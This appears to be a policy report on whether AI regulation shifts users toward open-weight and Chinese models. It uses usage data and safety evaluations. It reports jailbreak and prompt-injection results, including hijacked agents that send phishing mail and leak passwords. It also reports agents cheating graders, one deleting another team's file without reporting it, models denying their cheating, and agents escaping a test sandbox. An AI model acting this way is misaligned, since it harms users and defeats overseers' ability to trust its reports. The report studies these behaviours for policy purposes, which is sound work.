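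From June 13 to 15, when Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter, GLM-5.1 processed 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, which was less than usual. Its use should have risen if people who had lost Fable 5 were turning to whatever Chinese model was available. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 together processed 262 billion tokens on June 16 and 600 billion on June 17.

This timing suggests that the launch attracted users and the suspension alone did not. The timing isn't conclusive, because two of the three days were a weekend, and GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable 5. People annoyed about losing Fable 5 may have been more willing to try GLM-5.2. Z.ai may also have rushed the release to take advantage of the suspension, since Interconnects calls a Saturday launch unusual. In that case, the suspension would have affected use of GLM indirectly.

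Even if every point Anthropic lost after its peak had gone to GLM, that would explain only a little more than half of GLM's gain. The rest must have come from other companies' customers or from new use.

### What businesses paid for

Business spending records show no move away from Anthropic. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 percent, then to 43.5 percent in July and 43.8 percent in August.

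Ramp estimates the use of open-weight and Chinese models from payments to platforms that serve many models. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share paying for such a platform rose from 5.8 percent in June to 6.1 percent in July and 6.4 percent in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* notes that this measure probably overstates the use of open-weight models, because the platforms sell closed models too. Businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing American companies.

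Ramp counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it pays Anthropic anything, so a company that moved half its work from Claude to GLM would still count. A monthly figure could also hide a jump within June. The data do rule out large numbers of businesses cancelling their Anthropic accounts.

The model was also too new for many companies to have built it into their operations. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's judgement that Anthropic's direct losses would be limited because Fable 5 had been available for only 72 hours. A company that lost a model it had used for a year would face more disruption, but it would also find it harder to leave the provider.

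### GPT-5.6, a delay before release

While Fable 5 was suspended, the government also sought to restrict OpenAI's next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

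About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The model was open to everyone by July 9, after a review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks.

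Nobody lost a model they were already using. OpenAI's customers kept GPT-5.5 while they waited about two weeks for a better model or, in some cases, a cheaper one. OpenAI said the mid-sized version of GPT-5.6 performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price.

No study has followed these customers, but the available figures show no obvious loss. OpenAI's share on OpenRouter was 4.3 percent in the week before the limited release and 4.5 percent in the week when it began. The share of businesses paying OpenAI rose slightly in July, to 39.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, made up 25 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI that month, so customers took it up despite the delay.

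This is the closest recent case to a law requiring approval before release, and the result fits the earlier reasoning that a review of a few weeks would drive few people away. But OpenAI had already been showing the model to the government for a month, and both sides expected the restriction to end soon. A review with no deadline could affect customers quite differently.

### A short shock and a lasting burden

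The shift in use during the suspension is not a reliable upper limit on what a rule could cause. A cut-off is much harsher than a compliance burden, but this one was short, and users had reason to think it would be. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on the first day and promised to restore access as soon as it could. Users who expect a model back within weeks may well wait, and they have less reason to spend time testing an alternative than users facing a permanent rule.

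The pace that Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, about five and a half weeks to complete half of a shift, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If users responded to a burden at the same pace, the portion of the eventual shift visible after 19 days, or 2.7 weeks, would be:

1 − 0.5^(2.7 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 29 percent

A permanent burden that pushed users away as strongly as the cutoff did would therefore cause a shift about three and a half times as large as the one seen after 19 days. But most burdens would push users away far less strongly than a complete loss of access, so the episode does not show whether a typical permanent burden would cause a larger or smaller shift than the one seen after 19 days.

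The directive also left users an easy way to stay with Anthropic, since it did not apply to Opus 4.8. A law that delayed new models would do the same, because the previous model would remain on sale. But a law that required intrusive safeguards on all of a company's leading models would remove that option. It would also apply to Anthropic's main American competitors, whereas the directive did not affect the models OpenAI and Google already had on the market. Users who disliked the safeguards would have fewer models without them to choose from at these companies, so open-weight and foreign models would look more attractive.

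The suspension was also a worse shock than an ordinary rule because it came without warning, and customers learned that a government could remove a model overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that countries without leading AI developers of their own must now treat access to American models as something the US government can revoke. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 with no contractual remedy. Among other measures, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping open-weight models available as insurance.

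If companies outside the United States adopt more Chinese models because of the June 2026 cut-off, they will do so out of fear of another sudden cut-off. A predictable duty to test models or publish safety plans does not create that fear, and clear rules with a fixed procedure might reduce it. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

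### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An earlier cut-off in Italy had a different result. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. They found that Italian developers' output on GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, according to Google searches and data on Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Their later paper, with a larger sample, found more mixed effects. Hua summarises it as finding no change in the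 overall output of experienced developers.

The rise in the use of tools that make a connection appear to come from another country, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), suggests that many Italians kept using ChatGPT rather than replacing it. Few comparable alternatives existed, since the open-weight models of early 2023 were much weaker than ChatGPT.

Evasion of this kind matters less to the argument about burdens on developers. The German and American versions of ChatGPT had the same safeguards as the Italian one, so Italians who reached them escaped their own regulator but did not move to a less-tested model. A VPN also doesn't help users who object that a model refuses too many requests in every country. It would help if a developer made a model stricter in one region than in another, or withheld a model from one region, as Meta did with some Llama models in the EU.

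The case shows that people will take some trouble to keep using a tool they value, and that they can work out how within days. A burden lasting years would give them plenty of time to do so.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used its models through intermediaries or VPNs. In June 2024 the company told them it would start blocking connections from unsupported countries on July 9.

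Within days, the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering free tokens or help with moving software to their own models. OpenAI's withdrawal was not complete, because some Chinese businesses could still use its models through Microsoft's Azure.

No public data show how many developers accepted these offers, went to Azure or found another way to reach OpenAI. The case is therefore useful mainly as evidence of how competitors responded. They paid part of the switching cost because many customers needed a new supplier at the same time. Z.ai's quick release of GLM-5.2 two years later may have been a similar response.

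A compliance burden would rarely create such an opportunity, since customers would notice it gradually and at different times, though a prominent refusal or a missed release could still be good advertising for a rival. The Chinese developers also had to leave the direct service, while users of a burdened model can stay. The domestic companies that the Chinese developers were urged to join were the normal suppliers in their market. The developers' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether an American or European company would choose a Chinese model over a somewhat more restricted American one.

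### Age checks on pornography websites

The best evidence that users leave a service because of a lasting rule comes from outside AI. Since 2023 many American states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. Some large sites comply or block visitors from the state, while others, often based abroad, ignore the law. Critics of AI rules fear a similar situation, in which a burden falls on companies that obey and their users can easily reach companies that don't.

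*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare states with age-verification laws to a weighted mix of states without them. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51 percent lower than the comparison predicted. Searches for the largest site that did not comply were 48 percent higher, and searches for VPNs were 24 percent higher.

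These percentages have different starting points, so they do not show that nearly all of the lost visitors went to the other site. If Pornhub began with 100 searches and the other site with 50, Pornhub would lose 51 and the other site would gain only 24. The study also measured searches, not visits, and its data do not separate adults from the children the laws were meant to protect, some of whom may have stopped looking for such sites.

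In most of these states Pornhub blocked visitors instead of checking their age, so the study mostly measures the effect of another cut-off. Louisiana is more informative about the effect of a burden, because Pornhub stayed open there and asked visitors to prove their age with a digital identity card. Pornhub's owner said that traffic from the state fell by about 80 percent. The company was campaigning against such laws and had a reason to emphasise the loss, but the figure suggests that a check lasting a minute or two can drive away most of a site's visitors.

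The pornography case resembles AI in some respects. A person using a free chatbot can open another one just as easily, and a company abroad may see little risk in ignoring an American state. Other features of the pornography case make switching more likely than it would be with AI. Visitors need no account, lose no work by leaving and can find much the same material elsewhere. Many also want to keep their visits private, which an identity check threatens. A company that has built Claude or GPT into its software would probably find switching much harder.

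In the Louisiana case, the burden also fell directly on every visitor. A safety plan or an outside audit requires nothing from an AI model's users, and it adds very little to the largest developers' cost per token. The Louisiana case is more relevant to rules that would make AI companies check who their users are, or to safeguards that users encounter every day. For consumer chatbots, such rules could plausibly send a large share of users to services that don't comply, and the effect would last as long as the rules did.

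## How the alternatives compare on safety tests and capability

If a rule does push users toward open-weight or Chinese models, the public is worse off only if those models are less safe. Less tested does not mean less safe, though people who warn of this shift often treat the two as the same. A model nobody has checked can still behave well, and some of the most heavily tested models misbehave badly.

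Leading Chinese developers publish less about safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in most comparisons their models have helped with harmful requests more often. But individual models vary widely. In a December 2026 test of how often AI agents cheat, closed American models had both the lowest and the highest rates. The best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones in capability, so they will attempt some harmful tasks that they cannot yet complete.

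### What developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally publish a system card with each leading model. The card describes how the company tested the model for dangerous abilities, harmful answers and misbehaviour, and gives the results.

Z.ai disclosed much less when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It reported strong coding scores, but according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusal of harmful requests. The American state laws are unlikely to change this soon, because they require a safety framework only from companies with revenue above $500 million. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace, the company would not pass the threshold until 2028.

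Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar gap. Anzen Research, an independent auditor of AI models, notes that K3 was released with a government assessment of its hacking ability but no audit of its honesty, refusals or alignment (whether it pursues the goals people intend).

Chinese developers have published some safety work. DeepSeek's paper on R1 in *Nature* (September 2025) includes a safety evaluation. The company rated the model without added filters as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and reported that it was clearly safer with the filters from DeepSeek's own service. In May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments along with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, promising to publish a framework for severe risks.

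The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top group, though none did better than a C+. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were well behind, but so were Meta and xAI. The grades are a year old, and they reflect companies' policies and disclosures more than how their models behave.

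### Testing by outsiders

Governments are partly responsible for how little outside testing Chinese models have had. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that until 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which many consider the most capable government tester, had published evaluations only of American systems. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders were indecisive. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the US government's voluntary review of new models excludes open-weight ones.

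Open weights make testing easier in one respect, because evaluators can run the model without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, CAISI needed versions with the companies' filters switched off, which only the companies could provide.

Open-weight models are less likely than closed ones to be tested before release, when the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back. Such testing matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But testing before the weights are published is possible. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before the weights.

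### Help with harmful requests

The starkest comparison comes from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent.

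Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. The 94 percent figure therefore applies to a company that runs R1-0528 on its own servers without adding filters. It may overstate the risk from DeepSeek's app, since DeepSeek found in its own paper that its filters made a large difference.

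CAISI is also a US government body testing a rival country's products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees it, presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore has a reason to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly.

CAISI's later work gives some grounds for trusting it anyway. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reported that the model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. AISI, which has no American products to promote, has reached broadly similar conclusions about Chinese models' hacking abilities.

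The GLM-5.2 results are more mixed than the DeepSeek ones. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused during ten tasks that involved developing working exploits, which had no openly criminal purpose and could each run to 300 steps.

It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured how often the models answered and how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested the same model and, according to The Next Web, found that it refused none of the offensive-hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

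The figures on exploit development reflect both a risk and a benefit. Hugging Face's security team and Andrew Ng found GLM-5.2 useful because it did this work after American models refused them. A test that counts every refusal as safe gives a model a lower score for helping a defender. The biology results are harder to excuse, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for such help.

The comparison again depends on how people run the models. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and GLM-5.2 without any, as it would run on a user's own machine. Companies that host open-weight models can add filters. Anzen found that some of its results for Kimi K3 reflected the host's behaviour as well as the model's, so two people using the same open-weight model through different hosts may get different answers.

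Mindgard, a company that sells security testing, told the BBC that it had got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that Moonshot had begun an internal review, was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and said it welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI". Mindgard's finding shows that the models' safeguards can fail, but not how often, and it includes no comparison with American models.

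### Openness without the Chinese connection

Tests by Gray Swan, an American AI security company, help separate the effect of open weights from the effect of the developer's nationality. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single attack gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4 percent of attacks involving chemical weapons and 2.9 percent of those involving biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7 and 6.2 percent. Both are closed American models, but Google's helped with chemical weapons about four times as often.

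Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people compete to make anonymous models misbehave. In the November 2026 contest, about 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia, at 11.4 percent.

A small rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

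1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 11.4% | 70% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent. Only about a quarter of the contestants broke any model, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. Still, the calculation shows that even the best safeguards mostly make misuse slower and more conspicuous. A developer that monitors its service can use the delay to close the attacker's account, but nobody can cut off access to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

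### Agents that obey an attacker

An attacker can plant instructions in the emails, documents and web pages that an AI agent reads while it works, and can hijack the agent if it obeys them. This weakness differs from answering harmful requests because the victim is usually the user, who has done nothing wrong.

In the 2025 evaluation, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the DeepSeek agents sent the phishing emails in 48 percent of cases, while the agents based on leading American models sent none.

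Nine months later, GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI placed 31 publicly known attacks in a simulated office's emails, calendar and documents, and picked the most effective one for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second comparison is fairly weak evidence because it used only one kind of attack goal and five runs per model.

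A company that moved its agents from a leading closed model to R1-0528 in 2025 took on a serious new risk, but one that moved to GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 probably took on a much smaller one. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's version of this test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 94.3 percent of the time.

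### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes satisfy whoever is checking their work without doing it properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The results follow.

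| Model | Weights | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the weak open-weight performers. The two worst models in this test were closed and American, contrary to the headline of Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which says that open models fared worst.

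The effect of a switch therefore depends on the models involved. A user who moved from Claude Fable 5.2 to the best of the four open-weight models would have an agent that cheats four times as often, but the worst of the four cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Upgrading from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon, which has a cheating rate of 8.0 percent, would reduce cheating more than most changes of developer, without changing the developer's country or the licence.

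There were only 25 scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The order of the top few models therefore means little, but the gap between them and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could give it a reason to please them. It says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy.

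AISI's work also shows that careful testing does not guarantee good behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating on a test can have serious consequences outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. They were supposed to be working on a hacking test in an isolated environment, but according to Faisal they escaped from it, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. This case is hard to reconcile with the assumption that closed American models are safe.

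### Political censorship

In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test had 190 politically sensitive questions, according to Daily Security Review.

The language of the question makes a large difference. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so these scores cannot be compared with DeepSeek's earlier scores.

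This censorship hardly matters to a company that uses Kimi to write software. It matters more in a chatbot that answers questions about history or the news, especially for Chinese speakers abroad. But none of the frontier laws deals with political bias. If a safety rule led people to use more heavily censored models, the censorship would be a separate drawback of the rule, not evidence that the rule had failed to reduce the dangers it was written for.

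### The capability gap

The harm a model can do also depends on its capability, and most estimates put the best open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. Testers usually measure the gap by finding an earlier closed model that the open-weight model matches and counting the time between the two releases.

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the same month that the best open-weight models were only four months behind (*Open-weight models*). For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in July, narrower than the gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the hacking gap was broadly unchanged.

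| Source | Models and abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | Broadly unchanged since July |

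The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI included private benchmarks, which a developer cannot have trained on, and estimated a gap of eight months. Estimates that rely on well-known public tests may therefore understate the gap. The estimates also cover different models. CAISI evaluated one DeepSeek model, while Epoch AI averaged over the most capable open-weight models since January 2026.

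Nationality is again a poor guide. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks.

On some measures the gap had nearly closed by autumn. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it 55, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Kimi also cost half as much as Opus 5.5. OpenAI and Google released newer models in November, so this comparison soon went out of date.

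If open-weight developers kept improving at the same pace, a one-month review of all leading closed models before release would cut their estimated four-month lead to three months. A review of more than four months could let open-weight models overtake the closed models still on sale.

### Less guarded but less dangerous, for a while

To do serious harm with a model, a person needs it both to agree to help and to succeed. In a July 2026 test, AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to build exploits for 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable American models, with their filters switched off for the test, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

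If the filters that ordinary customers face had stopped 95 percent of such attempts, the American models would have produced about one complete exploit in 41 tries (20 × 0.05 = 1), against none for the unguarded Kimi K3. Comparing refusal rates can therefore put two models in the wrong order for the most serious kinds of misuse. This doesn't prove that K3 was the safer model, because the 95 percent is only an assumption and a score of 0 out of 41 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, or three in 41.

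Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on the same benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The benchmark also gives credit for partial progress.

The protection applies only to tasks near the limit of what models can do. Phishing emails and simple scams don't require a frontier model, so for those crimes a less guarded model is more dangerous. K3 could also carry out moderately difficult attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

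Open-weight models are cheap, so attackers can make up for some of the models' weakness by trying more often. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the same simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But more attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, and V4 Pro did not get as far as older closed models.

There is less evidence about the models' ability to help with biological weapons. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading American models on biology tasks, but CAISI's biology test measured only willingness to help, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

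AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. While only closed models can carry out a certain kind of attack, their developers can watch for it, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can use it to carry out the attack without supervision. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight progress leaves little point in restricting closed models' hacking abilities. This seems too strong, since several months is enough time to repair many systems. But the delay helps only if people use it to make those repairs. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

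Kimi K3's failures were reassuring for only a few months. AISI found that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after the US government restricted access to Mythos 5.

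## What changes when a model is downloaded and modified

Most of the tests described so far measured a model in one setting, but people use the same weights in several. A person can use Kimi through Moonshot's own app or through an American company that hosts it. A business can run the model on its own servers, and others can train it further and publish the altered copy. The risk differs in each case because it depends on who sees the conversations, who could notice misuse, and whether anyone can fix or withdraw the model.

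### Four ways to use one model

| | Developer's own app | American host | Company's own servers | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The developer, often in China | The host | Only the company, if it secures the server | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can monitor misuse | The developer | The host | The company | Whoever runs the copy, who may be the person misusing it |
| Who can fix or withdraw the model | The developer, for all the app's users | The host, for its own customers | The company, for itself | Whoever runs the copy, but other copies remain |
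| Which safeguards remain | Refusal training and the developer's filters | Refusal training and any filters the host adds | Refusal training and any filters the company adds | Refusals may be weaker or gone; filters only if someone adds them |

The last column overlaps with the others, since a fine-tuned copy can itself run on a host or a private server.

A developer can correct a fault in its own service for all users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but existing copies would keep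 working.

A host has similar powers over its own customers. It receives every prompt, so it can look for misuse and close accounts, and it can replace a faulty model. Its contract with the customer determines whether it keeps the prompts. The state frontier laws impose no duties on hosts, so monitoring is largely the host's own choice.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers cannot observe or trace how a model is used once they have published its weights. If developers issue a corrected version, it helps only where hosts and other users install it. Z.ai wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so this is partly a developer's admission about its own products.

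Companies that run a model themselves have to handle monitoring and repairs alone, and many people who do so are careless. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily internet scans for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for running models locally that has no built-in password check. The scans found such computers at 152,137 addresses in total, and at 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. For five known security flaws in Ollama, only 0.43 to 2.90 percent of the vulnerable addresses moved to a repaired version.

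These rates probably understate repairs, because a computer can change its address, and about a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. A well-protected company server would not be in the data. But a company that leaves its server open to the internet can lose the privacy it wanted from running the model locally.

### Why further training can weaken refusals

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Its refusals come mainly from a much shorter training stage afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that this later training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the model able to produce them.

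Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. If the new examples all show an assistant doing what the user asks, the model may become more likely to comply with any request, including harmful ones.

According to Gomes, Qi and colleagues compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 by training it on ten examples designed for the purpose, at a cost of less than $0.20. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken refusals. They altered this closed model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not limited to open-weight models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a related effect in a later closed model, GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes gave abusive answers after training on ordinary data. With closed models, unlike downloaded ones, OpenAI can check a customer's training examples,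 watch how people use the altered copy and shut it down.

### How much refusals weaken

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 altered versions. They sent each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the versions, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

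| Original model | Compliance before | Lowest after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 84.4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4% | 70.8% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3% | 21.9% |
| Google's Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 1.7% | 23.6% |
| Mistral's Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9% | 91.7% |

The researchers adjusted all the weights only in Llama and Qwen3-8B, and those versions produced the two models' highest figures. With a lighter method, the highest figures were 59 percent for Llama and 34 percent for Qwen3-8B. All the models tested were far smaller than leading open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which may react differently.

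The type of training data made a large difference. Training on general instructions or coding requests usually weakened refusals, while training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually did not. Even repeating the same training on the same model with a different random starting point could change compliance by up to 26 percentage points. A company therefore has to test its own copy rather than rely on someone else's test of a similar one.

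The finding about medical questions is uncertain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained a model on questions from the same medical exam collection and found that 33 to 38 percent of harmful requests then succeeded. The two studies used partly different safety tests. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a training method that preserves refusals better, which is an incentive to choose conditions in which ordinary training does badly. Still, a hospital training a model on medical text would be unwise to assume that the model's refusals would survive.

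Cao and colleagues also investigated why refusals weaken. The altered model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, they built a probe for each original model, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the model to classify a request as harmful or harmless. They then applied the probe unchanged to the altered versions.

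At the end of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, even the one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful ones. But just before the answer began, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the probe missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests at that point, compared with at most 3 percent at the end of the request.

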